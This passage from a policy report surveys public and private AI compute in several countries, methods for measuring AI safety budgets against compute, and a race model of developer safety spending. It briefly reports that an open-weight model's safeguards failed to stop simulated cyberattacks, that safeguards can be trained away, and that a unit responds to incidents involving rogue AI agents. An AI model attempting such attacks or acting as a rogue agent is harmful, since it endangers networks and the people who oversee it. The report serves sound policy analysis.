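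### The United Kingdom's public resource and its private neighbours

The British government buys machines for its AI Research Resource and gives researchers time on them. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) class this as direct provision focused on AI, one of four kinds of public compute they identified from documents and more than 20 interviews. They consider it suited to AI research, including safety research, but warn that it can entrench the dominant chip and cloud companies unless the government also acts to open the market.

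The main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 GH200 chips. Dawn, in Cambridge, adds 1,024 Intel accelerators, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s.

Japan's ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200 chips, has slightly more compute than Britain's Isambard-AI, but its stated speed is much lower. Prabhakar and colleagues give 6.22 exaflops for ABCI 3.0, while the official figure for Isambard-AI is 21 exaflops. The Japanese figure uses 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The British figure matches 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and each of these two differences doubles the number.

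The government aims to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, to 420 exaflops, or about 106,000 H100-equivalents by the same generous arithmetic. That would help British researchers enormously, but it may not increase their share of the world's compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI power capacity will grow twelvefold over about five years. If chips also became twice as efficient, the world's compute would grow about 25-fold, and the resource's share would shrink slightly even if the government met its target.

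Private sites in Britain will be much larger than public ones. In September 2025, Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a data centre at Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 Blackwell-generation chips, due in early 2027. That is about 58,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as Isambard-AI has. Europe 2031 forecasts that Britain will have a site of more than 500 megawatts by 2031. If that figure is total facility power, the site could hold around 460,000 H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, over four times the public target.

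British ministers can decide who gets time on the public resource and how much of it to reserve for safety research. To do the same at private sites, they would need regulation, a contract or the owner's consent. The size of the public resource is therefore a fair guide to the compute available for publicly funded safety work. It is a very poor measure of how much AI activity in Britain might need oversight, because it excludes private sites.

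### India's subsidised time on private chips

In India, the state mostly subsidises time on chips that private companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), companies bid an hourly price for renting out their GPUs. Approved users pay part of that price and the state pays the rest. *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*, in The Indian Express, notes that the government does not fund the purchase of these GPUs.

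The mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, told the newspaper in February 2026 that India should have roughly 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year, up from 38,000. India will almost certainly miss that target. The latest count was just over 45,000 in June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. A later bidding round covers 10,000 more, which would bring the total to about 55,000. The technology minister had announced a smaller increase, also in February, of 20,000 GPUs, according to Forbes India.

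These counts are a poor measure of growth in India's compute. An "onboarded" GPU is one that a company has agreed to offer, and it may not be installed yet. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs by June 2025. Some of the GPUs were also running before the programme counted them. A government reply to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025) reported that first-round bidders had already installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs they offered. The programme made those chips cheaper to use but did not increase India's total.

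The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). That gives at least 14,400 H100-equivalents. Converting the full 45,000 would require a breakdown by model, because the remaining chips vary too much in speed.

#### Idle chips and waiting customers

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let the companies sell GPU time to customers worldwide at commercial rates.

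Figures from August support the official. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, puts the total time approved for 237 projects at 9.3 million GPU hours. The projects would use up those hours in less than nine days if they ran on all 45,000 GPUs around the clock. Total use is probably higher, because the companies also have ordinary customers and the 20 national model projects may receive separate allocations.

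The subsidy on those hours is also small. The average winning bid after three rounds was about Rs 115 an hour, while users pay around Rs 65, or roughly 70 US cents (IANS, 2026). A subsidy of Rs 50 an hour on 9.3 million hours would cost about Rs 47 crore, or 1% of the mission's compute budget of Rs 4,563 crore.

Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) quotes start-up founders and investors who report waits of three to four months for GPUs. An executive at Juspay, a payments company, said he wished he could spend more on GPUs but could not get enough. These accounts and the official's can both be true, because the founders were mostly talking about chips they order or reserve commercially, while the official was talking about demand for GPUs in the public programme. A company that needs its own hardware for years may have little use for a fixed allocation of subsidised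 hours. Published data on waiting times and hours used for each chip model would help explain the mismatch.

The latest round shifts much of the risk to the state. The government will buy five years of time on the 10,000 new GPUs and allocate it to users as they apply. Buying all of that time at the average bid of Rs 115 per GPU-hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's whole compute budget. The government must therefore be counting on cheaper chips, fewer hours or more funding. If demand stays low, it will have paid for idle machines, though it could give some of the spare hours to safety researchers.

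By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 run by government entities, 76 by start-ups and small firms, and 27 by universities and other researchers. Davies and Vipra see such subsidies as a good way to support smaller companies and research, but say they risk simply subsidising incumbents. The successful bidders include firms backed by the Reliance and Tata groups, two of India's largest conglomerates.

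India's government has ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system for Delhi, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and has sought bids to expand the cloud that its ministries use. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement for a larger, 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, which would use Emirati funding and American technology and follow Indian rules on where the data must stay.

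### Gulf sites for foreign firms

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Its main AI company is G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42's planned campus in Abu Dhabi will mainly serve American companies, and the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners.

The compute for the Emirates' own government is far smaller. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi cloud with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips in operation, or just over 10,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle, an American company, runs it on G42's infrastructure, mainly for government and regulated industries.

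That cloud also shows why budgets are a poor substitute for chip counts. CNAS puts the cloud's cost at $3.54 billion, or almost $900,000 per chip. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a data centre with that many chips would cost about $320 million. The rest of the budget presumably pays for software, services, later expansion or several years of operation. An analyst who converted the whole budget into chips would overestimate the compute in operation about elevenfold.

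Saudi Arabia follows a similar plan through HUMAIN, a state-backed company. Woodward and Rogoyski report more than $100 billion of planned investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts, but warn that the company may not deliver. HUMAIN's announced customers include xAI, for a 500-megawatt site. The two countries' compute will grow quickly if these projects open, but much of it will run American companies' models. The safety work those sites need therefore depends less on local demand for AI than on the developers' plans and the terms on which the host government can inspect what they run.

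Export licences limit how fast the Gulf sites can fill with chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and HUMAIN of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That is about 88,000 H100-equivalents per company, enough to fill roughly a tenth of a one-gigawatt facility. Chips that American cloud companies install under their own licences would be additional. Unlike a site in Texas, an announced Gulf site therefore depends on who holds export licences for its chips and how many chips those licences cover.

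Joshi argues that the Emirates have gained bargaining power with Washington by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms. This is plausible, because the Emirates can build a data centre faster than any other country in the Carnegie Endowment's ten-country study. But after the Biden administration put them on an export restrictions list in 2023, they had to reduce their reliance on Chinese technology and align their security standards with American ones.

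### Japan, South Korea and Canada

A public research institute owns Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, which has been open to outside users since January 2025. The economy ministry also subsidises private companies that buy GPUs and rent them out as cloud services. Japan and the Emirates top CNAS's investment table and together account for nearly two thirds of all the money governments have disclosed, although the sums for different countries may range from early plans to completed spending.

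South Korea's national programme pays companies to develop models, and at least one of them bought its own chips. SK Telecom used government grants and up to 1,536 H200s to train a model called A.X K1 in about 73 days, and anyone may use and modify it. The model has 519 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), of which 33 billion are active for each token, or piece of text. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 8-bit arithmetic. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, ten thousand H100s could do about thirty times as much computation in 90 days.

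South Korea's plans are far larger. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country, with about 50,000 going to the state's programme and the rest to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If all of the chips are Blackwells, the total is around 650,000 H100-equivalents. Europe 2031 also lists two sites, of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, that have only been announced so far.

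Canada's federal government set aside C$2 billion for AI compute in 2024. Up to C$1 billion is for public machines, up to C$700 million is to help companies and universities build data centres, and up to C$300 million is to help smaller firms pay for computing time. Canadian universities and AI institutes run their own clusters, but the largest projects are private sites of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, which Europe 2031 lists as announced.

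### Foreign chips, cloud companies and licences

CNAS counts a project as sovereign if a government backs it, links it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. The definition does not require domestic technology. More than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those, or about half of all projects, disclose an American company as a partner.

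These programmes depend on foreign technology, starting with chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign compute project outside China without American technology. India has gone further than most in making the surrounding equipment. According to Financial Express' *How India is building a supercomputer network to beat foreign supply bottlenecks*, it designs its own servers, networking and supercomputer software. However, its AI programme still uses imported GPUs.

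A state that builds its own data centre no longer has to rent from a foreign cloud company, but it still needs foreign chips, spare parts and software updates. CNAS describes this as moving the exposure from one layer of American technology to another. The move is still useful because chips a government already owns will keep working for some years if it loses its licence to buy more, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day.

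In June 2026, the United States showed that it can quickly withdraw access to a model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this was the first time a government had applied export controls to the use of a running model rather than to chips or model weights.

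National compute alone would not have helped the customers who lost access, because Anthropic keeps its weights private. They would also have needed a different model whose weights they could copy, and people who could run it. The episode supports having chips, an open-weight model and skilled staff together much more strongly than it supports buying chips alone.

### The dispute over sovereign compute

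CNAS's index of government efforts to build sovereign AI listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, including 41 new ones in six months (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI, and that in countries that start with little, trying to build it would divert money from better uses.

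Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion partly depends on the index, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other. Both also state that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. CNAS takes that number from Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate, and Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS. In the newer import data, the two countries' share is about 82%.

Woodward and Rogoyski used the index's April edition, in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner. In the updated index, the figure is 63%, and about half of the projects added since January 2026 disclose no foreign partner. This may reflect growing independence or incomplete records. For example, the entry for the Spanish AI factory lists only Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify a chip, although the factory will almost certainly have to import its accelerators.

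CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) shows which governments are active and at which layers. It is a much weaker measure of compute, because it counts Adastra2, with 112 accelerators, and Abu Dhabi's cloud, with over 4,000, as one project each. India has the most projects, at 11, but may not have the most compute. According to its methods memo, the index also leaves out the United States and China, so it cannot show how far other countries lag behind them.

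The case for national programmes is strongest for running models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable open-weight models for its ministries and critical services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation supports their estimate. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 20 H200s. A real service would need more chips to provide working memory and serve many users at once, but even Japan's ABCI 3.0 could hold hundreds of copies of the model.

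The cost of the largest frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, a determined state can always build last year's model. Older models are enough for many purposes. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's models. About two fifths of the model projects in the index now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign models.

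Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo shows that allies will pay heavily to insure against losing access, but the analogy is imperfect because an AI cluster loses much of its relative value within two or three years, while a navigation system remains useful for many years with modest upgrades.

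Waste is a serious objection to national compute programmes. Tabassi (2026) warns that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism and to public investment that duplicates existing capacity or is stranded. India's low uptake suggests that even a programme that buys no chips risks waste. A government can reduce this risk by starting with users whose needs it has measured and adding capacity as they use what is already there.

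Whoever runs an open-weight model also takes on its safety work. The British and American AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. With a closed model, the developer can monitor use and block dangerous requests. A ministry that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model has to do both itself, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff to operate and adapt such systems would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year. For a small programme, that could be as much as the computers cost.

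CNAS and the British researchers Woodward and Rogoyski disagree most about what to do next. CNAS wants Washington to become other countries' preferred partner by offering more predictable access to American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski also want guarantees of access, but they advise governments to keep copies of open models and the capacity to run them in case those guarantees fail. Their advice looks safer for a government that depends on AI for essential services, because the June order had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies.

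## How to measure safety investment and set it against compute

Britain's AI Security Institute had a planned budget of £66 million for 2025/26, or about £11,000 for each H100-equivalent of public compute in the country. By 2029/30 this amount per unit should fall to between £570 and £940, mainly because the government wants about 18 times as much public compute. Even this rough calculation is possible for only a few countries. Governments publish some safety budgets, often without a clear yearly amount, and no AI developer publishes an audited series of its safety spending. The evidence consists of budgets, plans and company claims, and there are no formal models.

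The calculation has five steps:

1. List everyone who pays for safety work: the safety institute, other ministries, grant bodies, philanthropists and developers.
2. Decide what counts, and put doubtful items in a separate column.
3. Convert each sum to a yearly amount, and keep plans apart from money already spent.
4. Remove money that appears in two accounts.
5. Divide by a compute figure for the same place and date.

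### Deciding what counts

The British Budget of autumn 2026 shows how much the definition matters. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million of new money for "AI security", but only £120 million of that goes to the AI Security Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which techUK's itemised total leaves out. The table counts spending as safety investment if it reduces the chance of serious harm from an AI system.

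| Item | £ million | Safety investment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Yes | Tests AI systems and researches their risks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Yes | Investigates and responds to incidents involving rogue AI agents |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | In part | Guards against biological threats, whether or not AI contributed to them |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | In part | Defends against cyberattacks, only some of which use AI |
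| Vulnerability centre (NERV) | 70 | In part | Finds weaknesses that any attacker could use |

A strict count of safety spending comes to £160 million and a generous one to £455 million, nearly three times as much. Neither is wrong, but a country that switched from the strict count to the generous one between reports would seem to have sharply increased its safety spending.

American spending has the same problem on a smaller scale. Members of Congress wrote in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of the other $45 million may also be safety investment, because NIST's AI work includes testing and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives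 at its answers.

Not all of CAISI's $10 million is safety investment. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre. Two are the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three are spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. Without a breakdown by area, the $10 million is best treated as an upper limit for CAISI's own safety work.

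A budget line can also stay in the accounts while the work it funds changes. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes how the British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work when it changed its name from "Safety" to "Security". The American institute took on guarding against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Each institute's 2024 and 2026 budgets therefore cover somewhat different work.

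### Yearly amounts, plans and double counting

In June 2025 the British government announced £240 million for the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025), the government's science and technology department, spread this over four years from 2026/27, at £60 million a year. That is a 9% cut from the institute's £66 million for 2025/26, though comparing the four-year total with that one-year figure makes it look like a large increase. At 2% inflation, the annual £60 million would be worth about £55 million by the last year. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

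How much the £120 million from the 2026 Budget adds to the AI Security Institute's annual budget depends on the period it covers, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give. The same announcement promises £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs, and HM Treasury spreads another £23 million for an AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, the AI Security Institute's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers one year, the budget triples and then drops back.

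The first British funding was also a single sum. According to Kraus, the government announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that later became the institute. Counting all of it as one year's budget would put the starting budget far above the present one and show a false decline.

Plans also differ from actual spending. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match the final accounts, because it can move money between years and programmes. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's government decided to replace DSIT with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so anyone continuing the series should check that the new department's budget line for the institute covers the same work.

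Double counting usually happens when money passes from one body to another. For example, the AI Security Institute runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). A university that wins a grant will report it as research income, so the grant should count only once, either where the money starts or where researchers spend it.

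Two figures for the 2026 Budget also probably overlap. Professional Security reports £154 million for cyber defences, which likely includes most or all of the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre.

Gifts in kind carry the same risk and are also hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That sum probably reflects the price of the service, not what it costs the companies to provide, and a lab that uses only half its credits receives only half the value. Recording the hours or tokens used would avoid both problems.

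### What governments spend on their safety institutes

The British institute is the largest national institute with a clear budget. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Its £66 million budget comes to up to £660,000 per technical employee, but also has to cover other staff, grants, computing and offices.

CAISI's budget is about a ninth of that. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11.0 million for 2026, slightly above the figure in the House letter, and gives the 2027 request as $28.0 million. The request stands out because the administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had added. The extra money would pay for testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for analysis of leading Chinese models.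 Congress was still working on the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal presented the figures in June, so the $28 million should not be included in any total until Congress approves it.

Other governments have committed much less, or have made commitments that are hard to separate from other work. The sums below for Canada, Singapore, Australia and India are initial commitments, which later budgets may have changed.

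| Body | Money | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Another £120 million with no stated period |
| United States, CAISI | $10 to 11 million in 2026 | Includes trade and competition work |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from the 2024 federal budget | About C$10 million a year |
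| Singapore, AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, founded in 2022 | The centre became the institute two years later and does other work |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in late 2025 | Not a yearly figure |
| India, AI Safety Institute | Rs 20.46 crore for the "safe and trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission | Covers several years and several projects |
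| European Union, AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 125 staff in 2025, with only one unit named for AI safety |
| Japan, AI Safety Institute | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Cost has to be separated from the agency's |
| South Korea, AI Safety Institute | Part of a state electronics research institute | Cost has to be separated from the host's |

Headcounts need as much care as spending figures. Staff at the European AI Office enforce the EU's AI Act, but they also promote innovation, robotics and the use of AI in public services. Together they outnumber the British institute's technical staff, but counting only the safety unit would leave out people who check developers' risk assessments.

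India's safety figure can be compared directly with compute funding in the same programme. The safety line is about 0.4% of the mission's Rs 4,563 crore compute budget and 0.2% of its total budget.

### Grants and philanthropy

Public grant schemes increasingly mix money from governments, companies and charities. The Alignment Project, which the British institute leads, funds research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by early 2026. Its backers include the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and it supports researchers in several countries. Adding the full £27 million to the British budget would count some Canadian and corporate money as British, and would probably count part of the institute's own budget twice.

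Open Philanthropy, an American organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, roughly four times CAISI's yearly budget. The $40 million was for one round of grants, so it can't be used as a yearly total.

Because philanthropic grants can cross borders, measuring a country's safety investment requires deciding which grants to count. The choices resemble those for compute. A country's total could include safety work done there, work its government or donors fund anywhere, or work its researchers do with foreign money. If an American foundation funds a laboratory in London, the grant should be compared with the compute hosted in Britain, since both figures describe activity there, and not with the compute the British state owns.

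Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 of them did technical work. The count relies on his judgement of who belongs in the field and on guesses for the large companies. If it is roughly right, the number of people grew by about 40% a year, while the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on the trend, and it suggests that safety staff per chip has fallen sharply. But it doesn't account for how much each person can do with better tools.

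### What developers disclose

Developers probably spend more on safety than all the government institutes together, but outsiders can't check this because company accounts don't list safety spending separately. When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a long report on its safety tests, which gives the results but not how many people or accelerators the tests took. Pledges of a fixed share of compute, such as OpenAI's in 2023 to give a fifth to one safety programme, don't show how much was actually used.

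Anthropic provided an example of the difficulty in 2026 when, by its own account, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the move would be worth $75 million a year, seven times CAISI's budget and not far below the British institute's.

How much of this spending counts as safety investment depends on what the engineers do. Protecting model weights from theft clearly counts. Keeping a service from crashing mostly doesn't, because customers would demand that anyway, and neither does most privacy work, which is ordinary data protection. If a third of the engineers protect weights or do similar work, the safety investment is $25 million a year, or about $6 million in total if the move lasts only three months.

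The company may not have spent any more either, because the engineers were already on its payroll and only their work changed. This still counts as a real increase in the safety share, but only after subtracting any product safety work the same engineers did before.

Outsiders can roughly estimate the size of a company's safety staff, for example by counting the employees named on its safety papers. This count leaves out people who don't publish, such as those who build monitoring systems or guard the model weights, and it includes researchers who spend most of their time on other projects. It is more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies with different publication policies. Safety compute is harder to estimate because a paper may report only a small share of the experiments the team ran.

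Company statements therefore belong in their own column, with the date and exact wording. A usable disclosure would give full-time staff, accelerator hours and payments to outside testers for the same year, and specify which security and reliability work those figures include. An auditor could check the figures against payroll and the computing schedule.

### The British ratio at two dates

Britain is one of the few countries with both a yearly AI safety budget and official figures for current and target public compute. The numerator of the safety-to-compute ratio is the AI Security Institute's budget alone, a narrow but clear measure of public safety investment. For 2029/30, that budget is £60 million in DSIT's plan, or £100 million if the extra £120 million is spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28.

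**Public compute.** The country's public AI machines have about 5,900 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in Isambard-AI. The ratio for 2025/26 is

£66 million ÷ 5,900 = about £11,200 per H100-equivalent

The government's compute target for 2030 equals about 106,000 H100-equivalents. If it is met, the ratio for 2029/30 would be £570 or £940, a fall of over 90% either way. If it is missed, the ratio would be higher, but not because of any extra spending on safety.

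**All hosted compute.** There is no good count of the AI compute in Britain, so this figure rests on an assumption. Europe has about 5% of the world's compute, or a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Britain has 15% of that, roughly its share of the European economy, it hosts about 160,000, and the institute's budget comes to around £410 per H100-equivalent.

If Europe's AI power capacity grows steadily to the level that Europe 2031 forecasts, it will be roughly eight times as large by spring 2030. If Britain keeps pace, it will have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, even without more efficient chips. Safety investment would then fall to £47 or £78 per H100-equivalent. If Britain's share of Europe's compute is half as large as assumed here, all of these ratios double, but they still fall by the same proportion.

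**Developers' budgets.** Ideally, this denominator would be everything that AI developers in Britain spend in a year. Two published figures are poor substitutes. Prabhakar and colleagues quote private AI investment of $4.5 billion in Britain in 2024, about £3.5 billion. The institute's budget equals 1.9% of that. The figure covers investment in AI companies of all kinds and probably misses Google's spending on its DeepMind laboratory in London. techUK cites an estimate of £694 million a year for British research and development on open-source AI, which would raise the ratio to 9.5%.

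There is no matching figure for 2029/30. With a budget of £60 million, private investment would have to fall by 9% for the ratio to stay at 1.9%. With £100 million, investment could grow to £5.3 billion before the ratio fell below 1.9%.

| Denominator | 2025/26 | 2029/30, £60 million | 2029/30, £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | £11,200 per H100-equivalent | £570 | £940 |
| All hosted compute (assumed) | £410 per H100-equivalent | £47 | £78 |
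| Private AI investment | 1.9% | No figure | No figure |

The institute's budget falls by 9% or rises by 52% over the period, depending on the extra money. The ratio of its budget to compute falls in both cases, by a factor of 12 to 20 for public compute and 5 to 9 for hosted compute. That conclusion is fairly safe, because compute would have to grow very slowly to reverse it.

A minister checking whether safety work keeps up with the state's own machines can use public compute as the denominator, while a regulator is better served by hosted compute. Measuring how much of the industry's money goes to safety requires developers' budgets in the denominator and their own safety spending in the numerator. The 1.9% above is not a true safety share because it compares government safety funding with private investment.

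#### Comparing money with money

Measuring safety spending as a share of a programme's budget avoids most of the uncertainty about chips. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the British government set aside £2 billion in 2025 for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including the £240 million for the institute. Safety's share of the plan was therefore 12%, compared with 0.2% for India's mission, although the two programmes cover different things.

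The share still depends on which programme the institute's funding is compared with. *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years. The institute's £240 million is 15% of that. Adding the £1.6 billion to the £2 billion would give a lower share but could count some money twice, because the research funder carries out some AI work on the department's behalf.

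The same spending review includes up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute's four-year budget would be 32% of that maximum, but this is a poor comparison because the machine will serve all kinds of science and should run for longer than four years.

### What the ratio cannot show

A ratio to compute implies that safety work should grow in step with the chips, but much of it depends more on people. Suppose a team tests SK Telecom's A.X K1, with its 33 billion active parameters, on 10,000 tasks that take 100,000 tokens each. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the tests need

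2 × 33 billion × 1 billion tokens = about 7 × 10^19 FLOP

Training the model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30,000 times as much as one round of tests. A hundred rounds would therefore use well under 1% of the training compute. The main expense is finding specialists who can design tasks that reveal a dangerous ability and then review what the model did.

Other safety work does grow with compute. If a developer runs a second model, a tenth of the size, to check all of the first model's inputs and outputs, monitoring adds about 10% to the compute used for inference, however many customers there are. So a developer that mostly serves customers may need a steady share of compute for safety, while a government institute that mostly tests new models may not.

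Safety testing in one country can also benefit users in others. CAISI's $10 million comes to about 70 US cents for each of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States, while the British figure is more than £400. This gap doesn't make Britain hundreds of times safer, because the British institute has access agreements with the major developers, most of them American, and a fault it finds in an American model can be fixed for users everywhere. Britain's ratio is high partly because it hosts little compute and tests models trained in other countries. If every country aimed for the British ratio, many would pay for the same tests.

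A low ratio of safety spending to compute can be adequate if a country's chips mainly run models that others have tested well. Money can still be wasted when the ratio is high. An institute might receive £100 million but fail to hire the people it needs because developers pay them several times as much, or it might find serious faults that no one is obliged to fix. It therefore helps to report results alongside spending, such as how many major models the institute tested before release and how many of the faults it found were fixed.

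The ratio of safety funding to compute is least reliable when a country has little compute. If Britain had not built Isambard-AI, its public AI compute would consist mainly of Dawn's 400 or so H100-equivalents, and the institute's £66 million would come to about £165,000 per H100-equivalent. The ratio would be almost 15 times as high, even though British researchers would have far less compute for safety work.

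## When more compute leads competing developers to spend less on safety

Cheaper compute can make competing AI developers less safe even if they spend more on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model of a race between developers to show that this depends on whether gains in performance undermine safety faster than extra compute can restore it. Measurements on small open AI models mostly suggest that performance gains don't undermine safety that quickly, but the largest models could behave differently.

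### The model of the race

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Staff and data don't appear separately. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Performance of the developer's system |
| s | Odds that the developer does not cause a disaster (s = 9 means nine to one, or 90%) |
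| Xp, Xs | Compute used for performance and for safety |
| B, A | How productive the developer is at performance and at safety |
| β, α | How strongly performance and safety respond to their own compute (at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result) |
| θ | Strength of the safety-performance trade-off |
| r | Price of a unit of compute |
| d | What a disaster costs each developer, if winning the race is worth 1 |

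If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. The value of θ can also be negative, when only safe products perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all developers. Its own chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1+s). In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance that nobody does, σ, is the product of the individual chances. Two developers at 90% each have an 81% chance of avoiding disaster together. In a second version only the winner can cause one. In the main version, each developer tries to maximise

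σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

which is the expected prize, minus the expected loss from a disaster, minus the bill for compute. The developers choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve by changing its own choice alone.

In the model, a fall in r represents the growth of national compute. If a country builds many data centres and any developer can rent them, compute should become cheaper. The match is imperfect because demand can grow as fast as supply and keep prices up. A larger prize has the same effect in the model as cheaper compute if the loss from a disaster grows in proportion. Under that condition, the results also apply if growth makes AI more profitable.

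The formula for performance has good support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ten times as much training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this has held from small research models to today's largest. The report cautions that the pattern could break down at larger scales and that the gains may not translate into economic value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, for instance, although its technical gains fit the pattern. The formula for safety had much weaker support when Jensen and colleagues adopted it. They cited two studies from 2021 and 2022 in which some safety measures improved with scale.

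### What cheaper compute does to safety

Putting the first formula into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

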